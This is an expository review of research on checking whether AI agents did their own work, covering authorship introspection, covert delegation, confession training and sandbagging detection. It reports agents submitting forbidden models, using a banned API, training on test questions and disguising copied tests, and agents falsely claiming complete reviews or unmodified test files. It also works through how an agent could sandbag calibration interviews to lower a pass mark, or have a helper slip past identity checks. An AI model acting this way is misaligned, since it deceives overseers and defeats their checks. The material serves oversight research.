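A language model stores intermediate results for every word it reads and uses them to write later words. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored results for the question with those from a different question, "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting", so that the inserted beginning matched the stored intention. Before the swap, the model reported an insertion with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 across five topics. After the swap, this fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

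The reverse also worked when the model had chosen its own topic and the researchers replaced the stored intention with a different one. The model then wrongly reported an insertion. This happened for all eight topics, although the researchers tried the swap at several moments and counted a topic if any of them worked. The swap could work after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report. The comparison didn't depend on the internal signals of surprise that G. and Lindsey had linked to the unspoken recognition described above.

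A match between a text and a model's intention is weaker evidence of authorship than it sounds. A fresh copy of the model that reads the same question will form the same intention, and may accept an answer that another copy wrote. A solver can also change its approach partway through, for example from filling shifts in calendar order to filling the hardest ones first. If its notes on the switch were gone, the finished program might not match what it had intended. Nobody has tested this on long tasks, and G. and Lindsey warn that their prompts were simple and their models well behind the best.

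The models may also be noticing that something is odd without knowing what. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time and never reported one when there was none. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tried a version of this on four open models and added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. The models often reported an injection in these trials too, even though the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more positive, and identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an intervention and where it locates it. If models notice only that something is odd, a solver questioned by an examiner might disown its own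 solution because it looks unusual.

The best figures on false alarms come from Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as one between indie and blockbuster games, and kept only those on which a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for one option into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether any of its text had come from outside.

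When the inserted text went against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted. It never disowned text it had written. With more encouragement, it noticed 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. On these short texts, a denial of authorship from Opus 4.5 would therefore be good evidence that the text came from elsewhere, but a claim of authorship would be weak evidence that Opus 4.5 wrote it.

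Results differed when Wang and colleagues used records of agents at work. On bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, Claude Opus 4.6 classified almost every attempt as not its own, including most of its own successful ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones, which suggests that they were partly judging who deserved credit. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own software work from other models' fairly well but was close to chance on ordinary conversations, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. Some of the apparent skill came from hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue, and its answers changed substantially once the researchers removed them.

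An overseer therefore can't apply one model's false alarm rate to another model, or even to the same model on a different kind of task.

### Describing a method

A model that solved a problem itself may still misdescribe how. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the one, then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. Lindsey cites such failures as a reason to doubt what models say about themselves.

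*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why this can happen. When a model explains an answer, it performs a new computation with the answer already available. This computation need not use whatever produced the answer, so the model may construct a plausible story from the answer alone. A borrower with a correct solution can construct an explanation in the same way.

The model did the addition in a single step, with no written working. But an agent that writes a scheduling program records much of its method in its reasoning trace, and can report it from there. The trace may not show where an idea came from. If the agent wrote "try the hardest shifts first" and it worked, the agent may have to guess why that idea occurred to it, and its guess may resemble a textbook explanation.

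Skill at a task and the ability to describe it can also develop separately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B to choose products on behalf of 100 invented characters. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, so one might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The training data contained only the choices, not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights as numbers.

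Early in training, the weights implied by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with the ones it was using. Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe anything. An examiner who asked the early version about its reasons would have got mostly wrong answers, even though it chose well. Smaller models did worse. Two of them learnt to choose well but tended to describe the reverse of what they did.

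Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to tell accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones without reading them. They built 32 pairs of models that made equally good choices, but only one model in each pair reported accurately on itself. They then measured which parts of each network mattered for choosing and which for describing. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. An overseer with access to an agent's weights might one day use such a test to see whether an explanation draws on the parts of the network that made the decision. So far the test works for preferences that training has built into a model, and it may not work for a solution that an agent finds once, during a task.

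More capable models won't necessarily describe their own behaviour more accurately. *Strangers to Themselves* compared what twelve models said about their behaviour with what they did on nine benchmarks, and found no improvement with capability.

### Following up on an explanation

An examiner who doubts a model's account of its method can look for contradictions in it. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) automates this for multiple-choice questions. The system breaks the question and the model's explanation into simple statements, then turns connected statements into yes-or-no questions, each paired with the answer a consistent model should give.

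In one example, a guest at a charity dinner is donating items for auction and another is handing out flyers. When asked who is giving, the model explains that the first guest is giving items and the second is giving information, and then picks the second. The system then asks whether donating items implies giving them. A consistent model should say yes, which makes its original choice hard to defend.

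Villa and colleagues tested the system on 20 starting questions. In the best version, 45% of attempts produced a question that got full marks from at least two of three human graders, and 30% produced no usable question. A language model without the extra steps got full marks 38.3% of the time. These figures measure the quality of the questions, not how often the questions expose a false explanation.

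Villa and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is no substitute for an explanation that reflects the model's real reasoning. For example, Haiku's story about carrying the one describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, so the model could answer any number of follow-up questions about it without contradicting itself. A helper's explanation of a working program can be just as consistent. Checking for contradictions is most useful against an agent that makes up its explanation badly, but it will also flag some agents that did their own work, since GPT-5.4 and other models often contradict rules they worked out themselves.

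### When the record is gone

On a long task, the software that runs an agent may delete the solver's notes or replace them with a summary. In the scheduling task, the summary might include the program's rule of filling the hardest shifts first but omit the failed attempt that led to it. If an examiner asks why the agent chose that order, the agent can still work out that hard shifts cause dead ends, and may say it saw this from the start. The reason would be sound, but the account of how the agent found it would be false, and a borrower looking at the same program would probably give the same answer.

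The model that answers may not be the one that did the work, because some agent software switches models in the middle of a task, for example to save money. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) included such switches in a benchmark of teamwork. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had edited a test file it was not allowed to touch. GPT-6 Astra took over and referred to DeepSeek's promise to edit the tests as "my earlier promise". In a separate run from the same starting point, Claude Opus 5.5 restored the file and told the team that it had made the change itself.

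A pilot case outside the scored benchmark is even closer to an authorship question, because nothing told the new model that another model had written the earlier messages. DeepSeek V4 Pro had cut a test file from 15 checks to four. It first reported, correctly, that one of the original checks was wrong, and then claimed that no such check existed. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each took over this session and described the correct report as their own mistake. Both models, and Claude Fable 5.1, handed in the shortened file as unmodified. Opus also wrote that it hadn't changed the tests, which was literally true, but DeepSeek had changed them earlier in the session.

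These cases are too few to establish how often agents are wrong about authorship, but they show that an agent can be wrong without trying to deceive anyone. It may claim another model's work because the conversation presents that work as its own, or confess to something another model did. To get reliable answers, an examiner would have to keep the original record and give it back to the agent before asking.

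### Checking which model is answering

To guard against a colluding helper that answers in the agent's place, an overseer who knows which model the agent is supposed to be could try to check that this model is the one answering. The work closest to such a check is Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*. In their test, a judge talks to an unknown partner and has to decide whether it is another copy of the judge's own model or a different model imitating it. Each possibility has a probability of one half. If A is the imitator and B is the model it imitates, A passes when

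Pr[B decides correctly] ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small margin.

Nine language models took the test. The judges looked for phrases typical of their own model and also set science and logic problems, but they could be fooled. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 accused its partner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, of exaggerating how Claude talks. Gemini admitted it so gracefully that Opus concluded its partner must be Claude.

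The total variation distance (TV) between the two models' answers limits these judges too. The best possible judge is right with probability 1/2 + TV/2, which is 52.4% for the studied borrowers (TV = 0.0475). If the helper is a copy of the agent, the best judge may do no better than guessing.

A weak model pretending to be a strong one should be fairly easy to expose, because it will fail problems that the strong one solves. In covert delegation, however, a strong helper usually stands in for a weaker agent, and a strong model can make mistakes on purpose. The helper can also use the real agent during questioning. Mitropolsky and colleagues let the imitator study the target model only before the test, because with access during the test it could pass every question to the target and imitate it perfectly. A helper with such access could work out each answer and have the agent put it into its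 own words, so the overseer would be questioning the right model but getting the helper's answers.

A secret stored in the agent's configuration has the same weakness. Mitropolsky and colleagues point out that a model could recognise its own kind by asking for a password, but an imitator could have asked a genuine copy for the password beforehand.

An identity check could still catch a careless substitution, such as a helper that answers in its own style or gives its own name.

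### Asking for a confession

The remaining option is to make agents more willing to admit what they did. In December 2025, OpenAI described training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. During training, the reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and had no effect on the reward for the answer, so a model that had cheated lost no reward by admitting it. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

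That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it then failed to confess. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, it failed to confess about a fifth of those violations. If it broke them in only 5% of cases, it failed to confess almost nine in ten. The chance that a borrower would deny borrowing could therefore be much higher than 4.4%.

Covert delegation seems suited to confession training, because the instruction to work alone is clear and an agent with its full record can tell whether it called a helper. But the training works only if the grader can tell whether a confession is true. If an agent hides a call well enough to fool the grader, its denial earns the reward, so the training may teach it to deny. An agent set on hiding its delegation can also confess during training and lie later, if it can tell when it is being trained. Confession training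 removes one reason to lie about the work, but such an agent has others, such as keeping access to its helper.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents borrowed their solutions and the other 900 solved the task themselves. Suppose also that honesty training gets half of the borrowers to admit it, and that 5% of the solvers wrongly say they didn't write their work. Then 95 agents would deny authorship, of which 50 are borrowers and 45 are solvers. A confession would be only slightly more likely to be true than false, so the overseer would need to check it against other evidence. If solvers disowned half of their own work, 500 agents would deny authorship and only 50 of them would be borrowers. That is the same 10% as among all the agents, so a denial would give the overseer no information. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned more than half of its successful software work.

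With the lower error rate, 905 agents say they did the work themselves, and 50 of those are lying. Borrowers make up 5.5% of this group, down from 10% before asking, but all of them chose to lie.

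## Agents that answer badly on purpose

A sandbagging agent misleads the examiner by deliberately answering below its real ability, whereas an agent that denies borrowing is trying to look more capable than it is.

Sandbagging makes a poor answer harder to interpret than a good one. If an agent with no access to a helper correctly explains how to adapt the nurses' scheduling program for two hospitals, it understands at least that much. A poor explanation could mean that the agent lacks the ability or that it didn't try. Asking more questions doesn't show which is true, since the agent can answer those badly too.

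### How an agent could gain from bad answers

An agent that wrote the scheduling program itself might answer badly on purpose if it expects tighter restrictions for looking too capable. When the examiner asks why the program fills the hardest shifts first, the agent might reply that the order doesn't matter. With the invented numbers used earlier (solvers answer well with probability 0.90 and unprepared borrowers with probability 0.30), three bad answers would raise the estimated probability of borrowing from 10% to 97%. The overseer would wrongly conclude that a helper wrote the program and would underestimate what the agent can do alone.

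An agent can hide its ability by answering questions about its program badly only if it could have got the program from a helper. Otherwise, the program shows the agent's ability, whatever the agent says about it afterwards. The agent could still pretend that it was lucky, which is believable for a multiple-choice answer but much less so for a long program that works.

An agent can also gain by lowering the pass mark. An overseer may set that mark from calibration interviews, in which the agent answers questions about tasks it solved without a helper. If the agent deliberately gives thin answers in these interviews, the overseer will take them as normal, and a later copy of the agent can use a helper's program and pass with equally thin answers.

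In this example, each interview has ten questions and the overseer will accuse at most 5% of solvers. If the agent tries its best during calibration, the highest pass mark within that limit is 7 good answers out of 10. The table compares this case with two ways of holding back, given enough calibration interviews to measure the scores accurately.

| What the agent does during calibration | Average score | Pass mark | Unprepared borrowers who pass |
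|---|---|---|---|
| Tries in every interview | 9.0 | 7 | 1.1% |
| Answers each question well with probability 0.60 | 6.0 | 3 | 61.7% |
| Tries in nine interviews out of ten and drops to 0.30 in the other | 8.4 | 3 | 61.7% |

An agent that deliberately fails one interview in ten hardly changes its average score, but it lowers the pass mark as much as an agent that holds back every time. This is because the pass mark is set by a 5% limit, which depends only on the worst few interviews.

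A corrupted pass mark mainly helps unprepared borrowers, which questioning would otherwise catch. Borrowers that have studied the solution gain little from it. If they answer each question well with probability 0.88, about 98% of them pass even when the mark is 7.

To plan this attack itself, the agent must also recognise that it is being calibrated and have goals that depend on what happens to later copies, because the copy that answers badly otherwise gains nothing. But a dishonest developer could train the agent to answer badly, and then it wouldn't need to plan the attack.

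### Whether the agent wants to fail

Questioning mostly can't show that a single bad answer is sandbagging, but if the pass mark is well set, an agent can't sandbag and still get borrowed work accepted. If it answers badly, the overseer will reject the program and probably start checking whether the agent had a helper.

The incentive is different when a high score is what gets the agent into trouble. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, worked this out for tests of dangerous abilities. In their model, each test adds to the agent's running score. If the total reaches a limit, the overseer shuts the agent down or retrains it. If it stays below the limit, the agent goes on to act unsupervised for T′ further steps. An agent that plays optimally can then expect a total reward of

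V = (expected reward during the tests) + P × T′ × μ

where P is the probability of staying below the limit and μ is the average reward from its favourite action. When T′ is large, the second term dominates, and the agent does best by keeping its score low.

In a simulation with 50 tests, the agent's favourite action scored 78.4 on average and its safest one 2.4. When the limit on the total score was 200, which the agent would exceed by using its favourite action about three times, it soon turned mostly to the safest action. When the limit was 1,000, it used its favourite for the first 5 to 10 tests and then held back.

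An understanding test normally gives the agent a reason to answer well, because a low score counts against it. The risk of deliberately bad answers returns if the overseer also uses the answers to decide how much to restrict the agent, since good answers can then lead to tighter restrictions. It also returns during calibration, when bad answers have no consequences for the agent.

Language models respond to such incentives when a prompt spells them out. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes early experiments. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues instructed models to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might give away dangerous information, and the models did so. In another study, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and warned it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse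 with the warning than without it, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

These experiments show that models can sandbag, but not that they often do so on their own initiative. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) searched the records of its past tests across many models and tasks and found no evidence of sandbagging, although some models had identified the tests as evaluations.

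### Protecting the pass mark

An overseer can make the pass mark harder to corrupt even without detecting sandbagging. The simplest precaution is to make calibration interviews look exactly like real ones, so that an agent can't tell when a bad answer will go unpenalized.

Basing the pass mark on the typical interview instead of the worst ones also helps. In the example, the median calibration score is 9 out of 10 whether the agent always tries or deliberately fails one interview in ten, so an overseer who works out the pass mark from the median gets 7 in both cases. This fails if the agent holds back in most of its interviews. Solvers also sometimes do badly without meaning to, and an overseer who ignores those interviews will accuse more solvers than planned.

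The overseer can also reward good answers, for instance with more freedom on later tasks, and promise that they won't lead to restrictions. An overseer who also worries about dangerous abilities can't honestly promise this about everything the agent reveals, and would do better to measure those abilities in a separate test. A reward also gives the agent a reason to cheat during calibration interviews, so the overseer has to keep helpers out of them.

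### Signs of deliberate failure

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem with patients who exaggerate an impairment, and one of their methods is to ask questions with two possible answers. Someone who knows nothing will get about 10 out of 20 right by guessing, and will get 4 or fewer right only 0.6% of the time. A patient who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

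Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested this on three small language models, using 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. When Cacioli told the models to underperform, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third did worse, but mainly because it favoured certain positions in the list of options, wherever the right answer was. When told instead to pick the least likely option, two of the models did avoid correct answers, with scores as low as 2.4%.

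In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer four-option questions at a given percentage of their ability. When asked for 60%, both still got more than 90% right. Claude scored 1.2% when asked for 20%, and Gemini scored the same when asked for 30%. Guessing would give 25%, so they could hardly have scored so low without knowing the answers. But when asked for 40%, Claude scored 22.4%, which is close to guessing and therefore much harder to identify as deliberate.

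So a score far below chance is strong evidence of sandbagging, but an agent can avoid such a score by guessing. The method also needs multiple-choice questions, and most questions in an understanding test are open-ended. An examiner could add some multiple-choice ones, for example by showing the agent two versions of the scheduling program and asking which would find a schedule sooner.

An examiner can also check whether the agent fails the right questions. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, borrowed a method from educational testing that gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

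P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. An agent that passes hard questions and fails easy ones produces a pattern that is unlikely at any level of ability. For example, it might adapt the scheduling program for two hospitals but be unable to say what the program does when no nurse is free.

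At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, this check caught 90% of runs in which a model held back on only one category of question, and 97% of runs in which it held back only after a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of runs in which the model held back on every question, because a model that does worse on everything looks like a weaker model. Comparing the model's current ability with an earlier record caught 84% of those runs. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind.

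These rates may not carry over to tests of understanding. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how often models refused harmful requests, and their "sandbagging" models were following instructions to be extra cautious. An earlier record of an agent's ability is useful only if the agent was trying when the overseer made it.

Rewording a question is a third way to look for pretence. *Same Question, Different Lies* assumes that a model that doesn't know something will be confused in much the same way each time, while a model that is pretending has to choose how to look weak and won't always choose the same way. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* that this check caught 67% of sandbagging with 5% false alarms.

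In tests, lie detectors that classify a model's text caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model. The detectors had learnt to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of whether the answer was deceptive.

The wording of a question can also hide that it is a test. *Playing Dumb*, a LessWrong post, describes asking biosecurity questions both formally, as an evaluation would, and casually, as an ordinary user would. Leading models that had been told to sandbag differed in accuracy by more than 50% between the two styles. Before the interview, an examiner could have an ordinary-looking user ask the agent about scheduling programs, then compare the answers with those from the interview.

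Asking the agent outright whether it is sandbagging is less useful. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models. Llama-3.3-70B, which had not been trained to sandbag, falsely confessed on three of them, and a smaller Llama model did so on six.

### Detection against a determined opponent

Most of these results come from models that made no effort to escape a particular check. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team tried to evade detection. It prepared five models, two of which it trained to underperform unless the input contained a hidden trigger. It also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

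A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts, ask follow-up questions and inspect the models' internal activity, but it couldn't train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only one model was fit for deployment, but that model was sandbagging.

That model had learnt to imitate the mistakes of a real, weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its answers. One of the harmless models was a copy of the weak model that the blue team was using as a trusted comparison, padded to look larger. The blue team expected it to perform better and mistook its genuine failures for deliberate ones. An overseer who uses outside evidence to judge how well an agent should perform can make the same mistake if that evidence overstates the agent's ability.

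Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. The setup also favoured the red team, which trained the behaviour directly into the sandbaggers so that they didn't have to reason about it in text someone might read. In an easier practice game, the blue team identified one of two sandbaggers and didn't accuse any harmless models.

In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) let an attacker adapt to a detector. They trained small open models to fail mathematics problems whenever the prompt mentioned an audit. A detector that used only the text of the answers initially separated the audited answers from the others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.978. The researchers then adjusted the wording of the wrong answers in the training data and retrained the model. They did this twice, and each round took minutes.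 The AUC fell to 0.560, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, although mentioning an audit still cut the model's accuracy from 42.5% to 2.5%. A check on the pattern of difficulty also missed the final version.

Soopal and colleagues adapted their attack only to the text detector, and nobody seems to have adapted one to the check that rewords questions. The 67% figure for that check therefore applies only to opponents who aren't trying to beat it.

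### Methods that go beyond questioning

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, need access that an examiner who only asks questions doesn't have. In the auditing game, probes correctly pointed to the sandbagger that imitated a weaker model, but they also flagged double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Soopal and colleagues trained a probe that perfectly separated their sandbagging model from the original. It also flagged 99% of the examples from harmless models with similar training, so it was detecting the training rather than the sandbagging.

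Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed detecting sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's weights. An ordinary model gets worse, while a sandbagging one may improve because the noise disrupts whatever is holding it back. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this after their game, the best accuracy with noise averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times on other tasks, a difference too small to rely on.

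Further training has worked best so far. In a second phase of the auditing game, the blue team could train each model on correct examples of a task. A single example restored the full ability of the sandbagger that imitated a weaker model, and the blue team identified it with confidence. The same training would also have exposed the other sandbagger, but the team ran out of time and finished with two correct classifications out of five. Some harmless models also improved, by about 10 percentage points on certain tests, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

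The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* reports on an experiment by Ryd and colleagues, who used much weaker models as teachers for a model that deliberately gave plausible wrong answers up to 90% of the time. They first trained it to imitate a weak model's answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that the weak model rated as good. Together these steps recovered 88% to 99% of its ability. With the weakest teacher, recovery on mathematics fell from 88% to 36% if the model could tell whether it was in training, because it could then perform well during training and underperform afterwards.

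Reinforcement learning alone recovered almost nothing, because it can reward only the good answers a model gives. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models trained to exploit this weakness. They resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities by deliberately underperforming during it.

Further training is better suited to protecting the pass mark than to accusing an agent of sandbagging. To set the mark, an overseer needs to know only how well the agent answers when it tries, not whether it was sandbagging. The overseer could therefore train a copy of the agent on a few examples of good answers and then give the copy the calibration interviews. The examples might also teach the copy to explain its work better than the original agent can, as they seem to have done for some of the harmless models in the auditing game. The pass mark would then be too high, and honest solvers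 would fail.

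## What agents have been observed to do

In most studies so far, researchers set up the behaviour they wanted to examine, for example by giving a model another model's reasoning or telling it to underperform. But agents have also broken rules requiring them to do their own work, unprompted. The best-documented cases come from a benchmark in which AI agents train smaller models.

### A download instead of training

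*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to train a small base model to score as highly as possible on a target benchmark. Each agent had internet access and ten hours on one GPU. Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations, and the leading agents attempted each one three times.

The rules forbade agents to train on the benchmark's test questions, or to fine-tune or submit any model other than the one they were given. Agents were therefore not allowed to submit the instruction-tuned versions of the base models, which the developers have already trained to follow requests and which anyone can download. These official versions averaged 51.1% across the benchmarks, compared with 23.2% for the best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) and 7.5% for the base models before any further training. Submitting the official versions would have more than doubled the best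 agent's score. The later version of *PostTrainBench*, presented at the ICML conference, reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent. Its abstract describes the same kinds of violation but doesn't give a new count.

In one run, Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, then submitted the instruction-tuned version. It wrote in a script comment that all its attempts had "produced garbage output" and that it would use the instruct model instead.

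This is close to covert delegation, because the agent was told to train the model itself and submitted one that someone else had trained. But it isn't clear that the delegation was covert. The agent wrote what it had done in a comment, though a user who only ran the model would never see it.

In an earlier version of the benchmark with simpler instructions, Claude downloaded an instruction-tuned model instead of training one. Rank and colleagues then changed the instructions and added an automated judge. In a later run, Claude noticed that the instruction-tuned Qwen model was good at the task, reread the instructions and went back to the base model. The clearer instructions may have helped, but they didn't stop Kimi.

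GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a different rule, which limited how agents could use OpenAI's API. Some of the benchmarks need an OpenAI model to grade the answers, so the agents had access to the API, which lets programs use OpenAI's models. A notice prohibited using it for anything but grading. About two and a half hours into one run, the agent noted in its reasoning that it was not allowed to generate training data with the API, and it switched to public datasets. Over the next few hours, its trained models kept producing garbled text. Around the seventh hour, it considered having the API write 200 to 500 examples of creative writing. It then ran a script that requested them from GPT-4o mini, and it didn't mention the ban again.

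In this case, the agent delegated part of the task, writing training examples, to a forbidden helper. Rank and colleagues think the ban was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. If so, the agent no longer knew about the rule it broke and had no reason to hide what it did.

### Training on the test

An audit of other agents raised 23 flags for contamination across five of them. Contamination means training a model on the questions that will later be used to test it. This makes the model look more capable than it is, but it isn't delegation, because the agent still does the training itself.

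Opus 4.6 was flagged 12 times in 84 runs. Eight of those flags involved HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times, writing in a comment that this was to overfit to the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro was never flagged.

The agents seem to have differed in how aware they were of what they were doing. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied test problems and added "_custom" to the function names, but left the logic and test cases unchanged. Rank and colleagues read this as an attempt to obscure the copying, and it is the clearest sign of concealment in their study. By contrast, GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on one benchmark's test questions, which the publishers had labelled "train", apparently without realising what they were.

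### What exposed these agents

The judge was a coding agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex. It read the code each run left behind and decided whether the agent had trained on test data and whether it had used only the permitted model. A flagged run received the untrained base model's score. The judge was told to treat data as forbidden if it was unclear whether they overlapped with the test. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed violations and flagged runs that had none, so some of the 23 flags may be wrong. The judge's instructions didn't cover the ban on using the API, and the evidence for that violation is in the agent's record of the run, including its reasoning.

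Nobody questioned any of these agents, so we can only infer how they would have done in an understanding test.

Kimi would probably have answered most questions well. It had written several training scripts for this base model and watched them fail, so it could have explained its data and settings. The model it handed in is a file of about 1.7 billion numbers, and even the people who trained it couldn't explain each number. The useful question would have been which script produced the file. Kimi might have admitted that none of them did, since it had already said so in a comment. If it had lied, the examiner could have asked it to train another base model, but a failure would have proved little, because agents that followed the rules often got poor results too. Comparing the file with the public model would have been quicker and much more conclusive.

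GPT-5.1 Codex Max would probably have passed questioning about its solution as well, because it planned the dataset, wrote the script that requested the examples and trained the model itself. It might have answered truthfully if asked where the examples came from, because it had forgotten the ban. It might also have sincerely said that it had followed all the rules.

An understanding test looks even less useful for catching contamination. Opus 4.6 studied which test questions its model got wrong, then generated training data aimed at those weaknesses, so it understood its method very well. An examiner would do better to give the trained model altered versions of the test questions, to see whether it had only memorised the originals.

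Agents also copy published answers. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Its *leaderboard integrity update* reports that agents that pass without showing the intended ability most often do so by finding solutions on the internet. The organisers now give such attempts a score of zero and require a full record of the agent's actions for every attempt that passes. An agent that has read and applied a published solution may well be able to explain it, but the record can show where the solution came from.

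### False accounts of finished work

An examiner who asks an agent how it did its work relies on the agent to describe it accurately. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this by asking them to review collections of files and report how they did it. The five tasks included auditing the security of a billing service and checking 240 mathematical proofs. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

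The researchers compared each report with the record of what the agent had read. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent saw a single line found only in that file. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed the review was complete. In another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in the remaining 19.6% it admitted it. The share of incomplete reviews in which the agent misled the user, by a false claim or by omission, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

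These percentages cover only incomplete reviews. About 55% of all 1,140 runs were misleading. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so an agent that loses track of which files it has read counts the same as one that lies. The researchers adjusted the tasks until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than for typical work.

The study also shows how an examiner might catch an agent that hasn't looked at its material. Smyth and colleagues hid between one and four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm that did nothing when it went off. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they or their subagents had read all the relevant lines, but only 1.8% of the time otherwise. If a review mentions the defect, the overseer can be fairly sure that the agent or one of its subagents read those lines. The test doesn't show which of them did, because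 the researchers counted reading by subagents as the agent's own.

A missed defect is weaker evidence, since agents missed about one in six of the defects they had read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, in some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. An agent can therefore read a file and still describe what it expected to find there.

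### Agents told not to delegate

Smyth and colleagues also ran what may be the most direct test of whether agents obey an instruction to work alone. They gave six Claude and GPT models the same five tasks in 1,200 further runs. The agents used subagents in all 600 runs where they were told to, and in none of the 600 where they were told to do all the work themselves.

Without any instruction about delegation, Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. When delegation was banned, neither model used them in any of its 100 runs. Opus 5 and the GPT models didn't delegate even without the ban, so we learn little from their compliance with it.

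Agents reported 69.6% of the hidden defects in the runs that required subagents and 49.9% in the runs that banned them, so obeying the ban made their work worse. But they may not have known this, and they were under little pressure, since an agent could hand in a poor review and call it complete. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke their rules only after hours of failure on a task with a measurable score. An experiment that combined an explicit ban on delegation with that kind of failure would better show when agents cheat.

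Requiring delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of incomplete reviews whose reports misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

An agent can also repeat a false claim made by one of its subagents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a review of the card's draft by another model, Claude Mythos 5, which had access to many internal discussions. According to the review, internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 could pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to analyse such settings in future, but gave no figure for how often Opus 5 does this.

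An agent that passes on a claim in this way is much like an unprepared borrower, even if it was allowed to delegate. Suppose a subagent reports that the nurses' scheduling program passed all its tests, and the agent repeats this to the overseer. If the overseer asks the agent which tests it ran and what they returned, the answers might reveal that it checked nothing. They would reveal less if the subagent had also supplied a detailed list of results, accurate or not.

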